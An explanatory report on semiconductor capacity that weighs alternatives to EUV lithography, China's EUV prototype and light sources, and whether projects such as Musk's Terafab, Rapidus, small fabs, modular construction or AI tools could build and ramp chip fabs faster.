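Suppose an electron-beam machine writes a pattern covering half of a 300 mm wafer, using a resist that needs 100 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre. The wafer needs about 35,000 microcoulombs. At a total beam current of 1 microampere, or 1 microcoulomb a second, one layer takes almost ten hours. An EUV machine takes 16 seconds, so matching it would take about 2,200 electron-beam machines.

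Splitting the current among many electron beams lets the machine draw in many places at once. But electrons repel each other, so a higher total current blurs the pattern unless the beams run in separate columns. The Dutch company Mapper Lithography spent more than a decade on a machine with thousands of beams. The company went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents.

In 2025 researchers in Hangzhou presented Xizhi, a Chinese electron-beam machine that draws lines 8 nm wide. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says the project has been heavily advertised and will probably bring little commercial return. Such machines are useful for research chips and small batches, where a set of masks would cost too much. No developer has given a credible date for using them to make large numbers of AI chips.

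### Particle accelerators as light sources

A free-electron laser makes EUV light without tin. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets whose direction alternates. The electrons swing from side to side and give off light, which pushes them into clumps. 华尔街见闻's *马斯克，要颠覆EUV光刻机？* explains that the light from N electrons in a clump adds up in step, so its power grows with N² instead of N. A thousand clumped electrons therefore give off a million times as much light as one.

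The wavelength is

λ = λu × (1 + K²/2) / (2γ²)

Here λu is the distance over which the magnets' pattern repeats, K describes the strength of the magnets, and γ is the electron's total energy divided by its energy at rest. With λu = 2 cm and K = 1, producing 13.5 nm light requires a γ of about 1,050, which corresponds to an electron energy of roughly 540 million electronvolts. Physicists have built such lasers for decades, and one in Hamburg reached wavelengths near 13.5 nm in 2006.

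The American start-up xLight wants to build one large laser for a whole fab and send its light to ASML's scanners. *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Liang, 2026) compares this arrangement to a utility. The company has said one laser could serve up to 20 scanners, and it aims to connect a prototype to a scanner by 2028. In June 2026 it was still raising $350 million to build the source, according to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026).

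Even if xLight succeeds, a new light source doesn't add scanners, and each scanner would still need mirrors from Zeiss and stages from ASML. In the earlier example of a machine that spends 7 seconds exposing a wafer and 9 seconds moving and measuring, four times as much light raises output from 220 to about 325 wafers an hour, a 47% increase. That would be a large gain if it reached hundreds of machines. But the mirrors would have to survive the extra heat, and a fault in one laser could stop 20 scanners. ASML is also raising the power of its own source, which fits its existing machines and doesn't require a fab to build a particle accelerator.

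Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on a different accelerator. Electrons circle in a ring, and a laser keeps them in bunches so short that the electrons give off light in phase on every lap. A joint German and Chinese experiment in Berlin showed in 2021 that such bunches can survive one lap. The full ring would be 100 to 150 metres around. Tom's Hardware calls it an academic project, although AI Futures Project reports that it has received funding for a test site.

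Some commentators think Elon Musk's Terafab will use a free-electron laser. 华尔街见闻 calls this a guess. It also notes that these lasers could in theory produce light with a wavelength of 6 nm or less, which could print finer lines. The coatings on today's EUV mirrors reflect only light close to 13.5 nm, so a shorter wavelength would also require a new scanner design.

### X-ray lithography

X-rays have wavelengths of about 10 nm or less, so they blur much less than EUV light at the edges of a pattern. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s. They had no practical lenses or mirrors to shrink the image, so they held a mask just above the wafer and shone X-rays through it. The smallest feature this can print is roughly the square root of the product of the wavelength and the gap between mask and wafer. With a wavelength of 1 nm and a gap of 10 micrometres, that is 100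 nm. Printing 12 nm features would need a gap of about 0.14 micrometres, so small that a speck of dust could ruin the mask.

Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, is trying again to print chips with X-rays, using a compact accelerator to produce them. In October 2025 it showed test patterns it had printed with 12 nm features, and said it wanted to make chips in its own fabs from 2028. It disclosed little about its optics or masks, so outsiders can't tell how it avoids the problems of earlier X-ray efforts. Substrate has to develop a whole machine and then a complete chipmaking process, while xLight only needs to supply light to a scanner that already works. AI Futures Project calls Substrate's effort more speculative than xLight's, and advises heavy scepticism about all such alternatives, though it doesn't rule them out.

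### China's EUV programme

China has a complete prototype EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers finished it in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but had made no working chips by the time of the report. The team took parts from older ASML machines and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The machine's main weakness is its optics, because the team can't buy mirrors from Zeiss.

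Separate Chinese groups are developing EUV light sources. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed one with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. It produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with another method, compared with roughly 600 watts for the light sources in ASML's machines.

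If a 600-watt source exposes a wafer in 7 seconds, as in the earlier example, a 15-watt source would take 280 seconds and allow about 12 wafers an hour. A 100-watt source would allow about 70 an hour, which might be enough for a country that can't buy a better machine. The source would also have to run for months without fouling its mirrors, and the rest of the scanner would have to work.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, warns against reading too much into a prototype. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), he says that Esol, a South Korean company that develops light sources for inspection equipment, could also truthfully claim to have made EUV light and printed a pattern. Esol's result has little significance for commercial chip production. Ahn suspects that China publicises its progress partly to persuade the United States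 that export controls are pointless.

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Dylan Patel | Working machines, but not many | 2030 |
| UBS | EUV machines | Unlikely within ten years |
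| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production of 5 nm chips | 2037 to 2044 |

A first working chip can come many years before large-scale production, so these dates conflict less than they seem to. AI Futures Project bases its forecast on ASML's history. It considers the Shenzhen prototype about as advanced as ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's first commercial 5 nm chips. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of each country's EUV effort, gives 2038 to 2044.

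A forecast based only on ASML's experience can easily be wrong. China knows which approach worked, employs people who helped develop it and has far more public money for the work than ASML had. AI may also speed up design and software, which AI Futures Project calls a large source of uncertainty. But Chinese suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than ASML's partners did. ASML could rely on Zeiss and Trumpf, already world leaders, and on TSMC, Samsung and Intel to test its machines. Even if China moved twice as fast as ASML did, it would not reach large-scale production until 2031 or 2032.

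### Masks, resists and inspection

A new lithography machine is of little use to a fab without compatible masks, resist and inspection tools. These already exist for multiple patterning with DUV. xLight's laser could use the existing EUV ones if it stays at 13.5 nm, though brighter light would heat the masks more.

Nanoimprint needs moulds with much finer patterns than EUV masks, and inspection tools that can find flaws in them. It also needs resist that flows quickly and comes away cleanly. Electron beams need no masks, but their resist has to respond to few electrons and still give smooth lines. X-ray lithography would probably need new masks, inspection tools and resist. China's EUV programme faces a similar problem even though the technology exists elsewhere. Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV resist, and they supply less than 1% of the country's more advanced DUV resists,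 according to AI Futures Project.

| Approach | What is new | Best result | Developer's date | Much relief before 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV with multiple patterning | Nothing | 7 nm-class chips on sale | Already in use | Some, with less capable chips |
| Nanoimprint (Canon) | Whole machine | 14 nm lines | 10 to 20 sales a year by 2027 to 2029 | Unlikely; memory first |
| Electron beams (Xizhi) | Whole machine | 8 nm lines | None for volume production | No |
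| Free-electron laser (xLight) | Light source | Light near 13.5 nm at research centres | Prototype on a scanner by 2028 | Very little |
| Electron ring (Tsinghua) | Light source | One-lap experiment | None | No |
| X-rays (Substrate) | Whole machine | 12 nm test patterns | Chips from 2028 | Very unlikely |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Whole machine | EUV light | Working chips by 2028 | No |

The dates for 2028 leave almost no time for the work that follows printing the first good layers. Approving a new resist takes 10 to 13 months, even when a fab already has a working process and a suitable product to test. Ramping up production takes another one to two years. A company that printed its first good layers in mid-2028 and met no serious problems would reach full output between mid-2030 and mid-2031, and only in the first fab to use its machines.

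## Could a fab of a different design be built and ramped faster?

A new design could save time mainly by shortening the ramp. Quicker construction saves no time if the building is finished before its tools arrive. The largest attempt at a new design is Terafab, a project of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. In early December 2026 it consisted of two building sites in Texas and talks with suppliers.

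### What Tesla and SpaceX plan

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Terafab Fever Dream Exposes Reality of the AI Chip Crunch* (2026). He wants one site to make logic dies, memory and masks, and to package the finished chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla and SpaceX would run the project jointly and start with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin, equipped to make and test any kind of chip. This research fab will cost about $3 billion, according to a news report posted on SemiWiki.

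Musk broke ground in August on the much larger plant, in Grimes County, northwest of Houston (WOAI, *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston*, 2026). *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) gives its planned floor area as 100 million square feet (9.3 million square metres), more than five times that of the world's largest building. The first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion. An ordinary leading-edge fab costs over $20 billion, so the first phase may be no larger than one of those. The project has also applied for local tax reductions, warning that it would probably leave Texas without them.

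Terafab has no manufacturing process of its own. SemiWiki reported that Musk plans to use Intel's 14A process, and Peddie describes the arrangement as a licence. Intel expects risk production of 14A in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028. Terafab would therefore copy a process that Intel was still learning to run, whereas TSMC's first Arizona fab copied one that had already run in Taiwan for more than two years.

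14A is a logic process, so Terafab also needs a way to make memory. Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that memory was his biggest concern (*In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*). TechInsights' *Terafab's Memory Wall* (2026) considers both partnering with Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron and developing the technology in-house, and calls the matter "wide open".

The project aims to make enough chips each year for more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing. In the autumn of 2026 it informally told equipment makers that it wanted to process a million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Musk had wanted that output in 2030.

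A million wafers a month would still fall far short of a terawatt. By Dylan Patel's figures for Nvidia's Rubin, 300,000 logic wafers a month are enough for about 59 gigawatts of chips a year, and 700,000 memory wafers for about 49. Musk's rule of thumb, one kilowatt for each die of the largest size, gives a higher figure. With 50 usable dies per wafer, the logic wafers would supply 180 gigawatts a year, less than a fifth of the goal.

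### A test for faster fabs

The time from the decision to build a fab to its planned output is roughly

time to output = the later of building and tool delivery + installation + ramp

Builders and toolmakers work at the same time, so only the slower of the two affects the total time. Installation and ramp come afterward, so any time saved there shortens the total by the same amount. The table's baseline is a fab whose building and tools each take 24 months, followed by 18 months for installation and ramp together.

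| Change | Building | Tool delivery | Installation and ramp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| Building takes half as long | 12 | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Tools take half as long | 24 | 12 | 18 | 42 |
| Building and tools both take half as long | 12 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Installation and ramp take half as long | 24 | 24 | 9 | 33 |

Halving only the construction time saves interest because the company can start building a year later, but it doesn't produce the first chips any sooner.

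The formula is stricter than reality, because late tools often reduce a fab's early output rather than prevent it. But a leading-edge fab can't finish a wafer without an EUV machine.

### Terafab's schedule

At the Austin research fab, constructing the building takes longer than installing the tools. Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (2026) reports that Tesla broke ground in April 2026. Drone footage described in BASENOR's *Terafab at Giga Texas* (2026) shows crews still working on the foundations on 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 15 months for the building and six more for installing tools. The article gives late 2027 as the expected completion date for the shell, which is consistent with that estimate if the 15 months are counted from the foundation work.

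The first EUV machine is due in mid-2027, so it may stand idle for months before there is a building to put it in. 吴 (2026), in *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单*, reports that at least one EUV machine due at the end of 2026 has slipped to early 2027. If that machine is Terafab's, the delay makes no difference, because the building isn't there yet. Faster construction would reduce the idle time, but finishing the building before the machine arrives would bring no further gain.

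If installation takes six months, trial wafers could start in Austin around spring or summer 2028. That rules out an earlier schedule Peddie reported, in which the research fab would make small batches of Tesla's AI5 processor in late 2026 or early 2027.

In October Musk set the second half of 2028 as the start of volume production at Terafab, according to 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026). If the Grimes County plant goes as fast as SemiAnalysis expects the research fab to go, installation would begin in November 2027, fifteen months after August 2026, and finish six months later, in May 2028. A wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to process, so the first ones would come out in August or September 2028. To meet Musk's date, Terafab would need good yields almost immediately, on a process that is also new to Intel.

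At the pace of an average US project, construction would take until August 2028. The plant would then need six months of installation and a ramp of one to two years, reaching full output between early 2030 and early 2031. Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that TSMC and Samsung take five years to go from starting a fab to volume production at high yield. He also said, "I don't know how to build a fab yet," and admitted that the project could fail.

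Delivering the tools may take longer than constructing the building. According to 吴, Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, at a cost of about $40 billion, though this isn't yet an order. That figure is based on $400 million per machine, the price of a High-NA model, so 100 standard machines would cost closer to $22 billion. They would make up about a quarter of the machines that ASML is likely to deliver from 2027 to 2030.

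KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reported that ASML was nearly sold out for 2027 by September. *ASML產能壓力浮現、Terafab龐大設備需求牽動AI晶片市場布局* (李, 2026) reported that in June ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called projects like Terafab a large opportunity, provided that ASML's own supply could support them. At Dylan Patel's ratio, 100 machines could make about 29 gigawatts of chips a year.

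Tom's Hardware reports that Terafab's buyers have also visited Japan, where they asked some toolmakers to deliver within months. Most etching and deposition tools take about a year to deliver. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* that the project is also seeking Korean suppliers, and that suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand.

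吴 reports that if Terafab runs late, Intel may make Tesla's next chips in its own fabs. This would avoid the wait for a new building, though Tesla would have to compete with Intel's other customers for wafers. Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted on SemiWiki, sees Terafab as a "15-year strategy" by someone who expects never to get priority at TSMC. A late start would matter much less for that strategy than for the shortage of 2027 and 2028.

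### Everything under one roof

Musk wants to put every step in one building so that engineers can learn faster. They could make a mask, make and test a chip, and then improve the mask, in what he called "an incredibly fast recursive loop", Wccftech reported. According to 吴, Terafab is intended to shorten the chip design cycle from 6–9 months to a few weeks.

A single site saves the time spent on shipping and waiting for outside mask makers, but not the 14 to 20 weeks that an advanced wafer spends in the fab. Wafers take about three times as long in a busy fab as in an empty one, so a lightly loaded research fab might finish them in five to seven weeks. A loop of several weeks is therefore plausible in Austin, but not in a large plant that keeps its tools busy. Engineers can go faster if they change only the upper wiring, because a fab can add new top layers to half-finished wafers kept in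 stock.

Musk said that, as far as he knew, no such building existed anywhere. But Samsung already makes logic, memory and advanced masks and packages its chips within one company, yet its 2 nm yield was about 55% in August 2026. Samsung's operations are spread over several sites, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that combining the businesses won't by itself produce a quick ramp. TSMC, which makes no DRAM, is well ahead of Samsung in logic.

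Integration also adds risk because Terafab would have to learn logic, memory and packaging at the same time. If each had an independent 70% chance of being ready on schedule, the chance that all three were ready would be 34%. Terafab could buy memory or packaging elsewhere if either ran late, but both are scarce.

### Isolating the wafer instead of cleaning the room

In a podcast interview in January 2026, Musk said, "I think they're getting cleanrooms wrong in these modern fabs." He bet that Tesla would have a 2 nm fab where he could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar, according to HotHardware's *Musk Says Tesla Will Build A 2nm Dirty Fab*. The newsletter writer damnang2 explains the reasoning that if the wafers stay in sealed, nitrogen-filled containers from start to finish, the air outside them doesn't have to be nearly as clean.

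Fabs already do much of this. Wafers travel in sealed pods, usually 25 at a time, on vehicles that run along the ceiling. A vehicle sets the pod down at a tool, and the pod opens into an enclosure with its own filtered air. A robot arm then moves each wafer into the tool, so in normal operation the wafer is never exposed to the air of the room.

This is why many fabs already let the room be dirtier than the strictest standard allows. damnang2 puts modern fabs at ISO Class 1 to 2, and Class 1 allows ten particles of 0.1 micrometres or more per cubic metre. In fabs with sealed pods, only the air around the wafer has to be that clean. The room is often closer to Class 5, which allows 10,000 times as many particles. Musk is right about the principle, but the industry adopted it decades ago, so he can save only on the air cleaning that fabs still do for the room.

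The cleanroom still protects the inside of the tools when technicians open them to clean chambers and replace worn parts. Dust that settles inside can fall on wafers later. If each of 2,000 tools needs opening once every two weeks, technicians open about 140 a day. They could put a temporary clean tent around each open tool, but that would slow the work and keep the tool out of production longer.

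Vapours are harder to keep out than dust. Small amounts of ammonia can spoil photoresist, and organic compounds can leave carbon on EUV mirrors. Particle filters don't stop these molecules, and some of them get past the seals of pods and tools. Cigar smoke contains ammonia and organic vapours as well as billions of particles.

The cleanroom also keeps the temperature steady. A 300 mm wafer expands by about 780 nm for each degree Celsius it warms, and its layers have to line up to within about 3 nm. Lithography machines control the wafer's temperature themselves and correct for uniform expansion, but this is easier when the surrounding air stays at a constant temperature. *Why does Elon Musk think he can eat cheeseburgers* (Hornbeck, 2026) concludes that sealed carriers and small clean enclosures could reduce the need for huge cleanrooms but not replace them.

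A dirtier cleanroom would probably save little. The building and its systems cost $4 billion to $6 billion in a fab that costs more than $20 billion. If air handling, filters and special surfaces account for a quarter of the building and systems cost, and a dirtier room halves their cost, the saving is $500 million to $750 million, at most about 4% of the cost of the whole fab. If the fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and sells them for $20,000 each, losing 3% of its good dies costs $144 million a year. These losses would cancel the saving in about four or five years.

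Hornbeck repeats an estimate that each square foot of cleanroom needs about 50 square feet of supporting space, which would make shrinking the cleanroom far more valuable. The ratio can't be right for a typical large fab, because a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres would then need two million square metres of support, more than the floor area of the largest building in the world.

A simpler room might also take a few months less to fit out. In the 42-month example this saves no time overall, because the tools arrive no sooner. Any extra contamination would lengthen the ramp, and all of that delay would add to the total. Memory makers have more to gain, since they lacked cleanrooms in 2026 and could have used almost any suitable floor space. But an ordinary warehouse also lacks a vibration-free floor, ultrapure water, gas supplies and exhaust systems, and installing these is much of the work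 of building a fab.

### Processing one wafer at a time

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is trying to shorten the time wafers spend in the fab. Lithography and most etching tools already process wafers one by one, but some furnaces and cleaning baths treat dozens at once, so wafers wait for a batch to fill. Rapidus plans to use single-wafer tools throughout its fab in Hokkaido.

Wafers also wait for the others in their pod. If a step takes two minutes per wafer, a pod of 25 takes 50 minutes, and each wafer spends 48 of them waiting. Over 1,000 such steps, the waiting adds up to 33 days. Smaller groups would wait less, but the vehicles would have to make more trips.

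Rapidus has said it aims to finish a wafer in about 50 days, compared with roughly 120 at other chipmakers. If engineers need three full-length experiments in a row during the ramp, the faster pace would cut the time for those experiments from about 51 weeks to 21, and the total in the example from 42 months to 35. Single-wafer tools also record data for each wafer separately, so engineers can try more settings in one experiment.

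Processing wafers one at a time requires more tools, which is a disadvantage when toolmakers are already delivering late. If a furnace treats 100 wafers in five hours, it averages 20 an hour. A single-wafer chamber that takes six minutes per wafer treats 10 an hour, so the fab would need two chambers, and room for both, to replace the furnace.

Rapidus has not yet shown that the method works in volume. In July 2026 it had a working EUV machine and a 2 nm prototype, but none of its 60 potential customers had committed to volume orders, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). The company broke ground in September 2023 and aims for mass production in 2027. If it meets that target, it will have taken more than three years, about as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab.

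That would still be impressive for a company that had never made a chip. But a new fab with few orders has short queues whatever its method, so early cycle times will be weak evidence of how fast the fab would run when busy. Rapidus plans 25,000 wafers a month, and 金融界 notes that Terafab's target is 40 times as high.

### Very small fabs

Japan's Minimal Fab comes closest to what Musk describes. Its machines are about 30 cm wide and stand in an ordinary room. Each wafer is about half an inch (12.5 mm) across and travels alone in a small sealed capsule. Researchers at AIST, a public research institute, developed the system with equipment companies to make small numbers of chips cheaply. The system writes patterns directly on the wafer, so customers don't have to pay for masks.

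The system shows that wafer isolation can replace a cleanroom for simple chips. But its features are around half a micrometre wide, roughly 40 times as wide as the finest lines from a low-NA EUV machine, so a particle that would ruin an AI processor can be harmless to them. The wafer is also too small for even one of the largest AI dies, which measure about 8 square centimetres, because its area is only 1.2 square centimetres.

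Even without that problem, output would be tiny. It would take about 270 lines, each finishing one wafer a minute, to match the silicon area of a fab that starts 20,000 ordinary wafers a month. Minimal Fab is useful for sensors, research and teaching.

Atomic Semi, a San Francisco start-up, also wants to build small, quick fabs with its own tools. Its founders are Sam Zeloof, who made simple chips in his parents' garage as a teenager, and Jim Keller, a well-known processor designer. One of Zeloof's home-made chips had about 1,200 transistors, while an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. The company could make prototypes much faster than a large fab, but neither it nor Minimal Fab has made anything close to an AI processor.

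Small fabs also make poor use of EUV machines. At 20 passes per wafer, one EUV machine running at its catalogue speed for 90% of the time can handle about 7,000 wafers a month. At Dylan Patel's lower estimate of its real speed, it can handle about 2,500. A fab with less output than that would leave the machine idle part of the time, while other chipmakers were short of them. A small leading-edge fab makes more sense as a place to learn. Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that he wanted to make his mistakes in a little fab before building a big one.

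### Factory-built modules

Builders already commonly prefabricate pipes and utility equipment, and they could do the same with whole sections of a fab. A factory would fit out each section with walls, filters, pipes and cables, and crews would join the sections on site. Hornbeck describes cleanrooms with movable walls and expandable air handling, which owners can rearrange more quickly than fixed rooms.

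Nanotronics, a New York company, offers small modular plants called Cubefabs and has promised to build one in under a year. They are meant for products such as power chips, which don't need the finest lithography. Nobody has yet built a leading-edge logic fab from factory-made modules, so any time saving over an ordinary project is unmeasured.

Size is one obstacle to building a fab from modules. A module the size of a 12-metre shipping container has about 29 square metres of floor, so a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres would need about 1,400 of them. Crews would have to seal every joint and connect every pipe. They would still need to dig the foundations and build a stiff, heavy floor for the lithography machines.

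Modules would help most where tools arrive quickly. Cutting US construction from 24 months to 14 would bring a fab's output forward by ten months if tools were available in 12 months, but would save no time if EUV machines took 24 months to arrive. Memory makers are better candidates than TSMC because they have run out of floor space and need fewer EUV passes per wafer.

### AI and robots

The largest reported gain from AI is in calculating how to distort the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly. Nvidia and TSMC have reported speeding this up by 40 to 60 times with graphics processors and new software. A calculation that took two weeks would take six to eight hours. This helps when designers change a chip, but a fab that copies an existing product already has the masks.

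AI also speeds up chip design. Wang cites a claim by the software company Synopsys that AI makes one early design task up to 50 times faster, but warns that this doesn't measure the time to deliver a chip. Even if designers finished in a day, the first wafers would still take 14 to 20 weeks.

Checking chip designs better may save more time than drafting them faster. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang also cites, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. Many of the others probably needed another pass through the fab. If AI found more errors before production, those projects could save months, and the fab would have more capacity for other wafers.

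A fab can reportedly raise tool throughput by 3 to 5% without adding machines. If all the 315 to 365 EUV machines likely to be in use at the end of 2026 ran 4% faster, they would do the work of 13 to 15 more. The reported gain comes from selected applications, so it may not hold for EUV.

Robots already carry wafers in every modern fab, but people still do most of the installation and maintenance. Robots that could open and clean tools would make Musk's dirtier room more practical, because people shed many of the particles that a cleanroom must remove. On a building site, robots that did half of 35 million hours of work would reduce the crew for a 13-month project from about 15,500 people to 7,750, which would ease the US shortage of builders. But construction work is much less regular than carrying wafers along a rail, and no fab project has reported savings on this scale.

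Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argue that AI could eventually do the work of chip engineers and then, with robots, of factory workers. More and better chips would run more AI, which would improve production again. The argument has some force for fabs because an advanced process has more than a thousand steps, and engineers can test only a tiny share of the possible settings. AI could also do the work of experienced engineers, whom TSMC and ASML struggle to find.

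Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that a fab needs competent people but not PhDs. He wants to buy standard tools, use them "in an unconventional way", and later modify them to run faster. If Dylan Patel is right that EUV machines average 75 wafers an hour against a catalogue figure of 220, running them better may raise output a lot. But TSMC has had strong reasons to look for those gains for years, and much of the gap may come from exposure doses and maintenance that Musk's Terafab would also need.

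Critics argue that the physical work limits how much faster a fab could be built and ramped. Bajarin describes chipmaking as a mature process with constraints at every stage, and C.C. Wei responded to Terafab by saying there are "no shortcuts". Wang argues that faster design can expose the limits of fabrication and testing instead of removing them. Musk made a similar point about AI in general when he told Dwarkesh Patel that "reality is the best verifier", and in a fab a full physical test takes months.

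AI could reduce the number of such tests by predicting results better and choosing a different setting for each wafer in a pod. Running two consecutive full-length experiments instead of three would shorten the ramp by about four months. This seems achievable with better versions of today's methods, although no chipmaker has published an example of AI shortening a ramp by that much.

Saving more time would require AI to redesign the tools as well as the process. No law of physics requires a set of EUV mirrors to take 12 months to make, and a sufficiently capable AI might find a quicker way. Zeiss would still have to build and test the new equipment before making mirrors with it. Even if this eventually halved the wait for EUV machines, a fab that takes 24 months to build would start no sooner unless construction also became faster.
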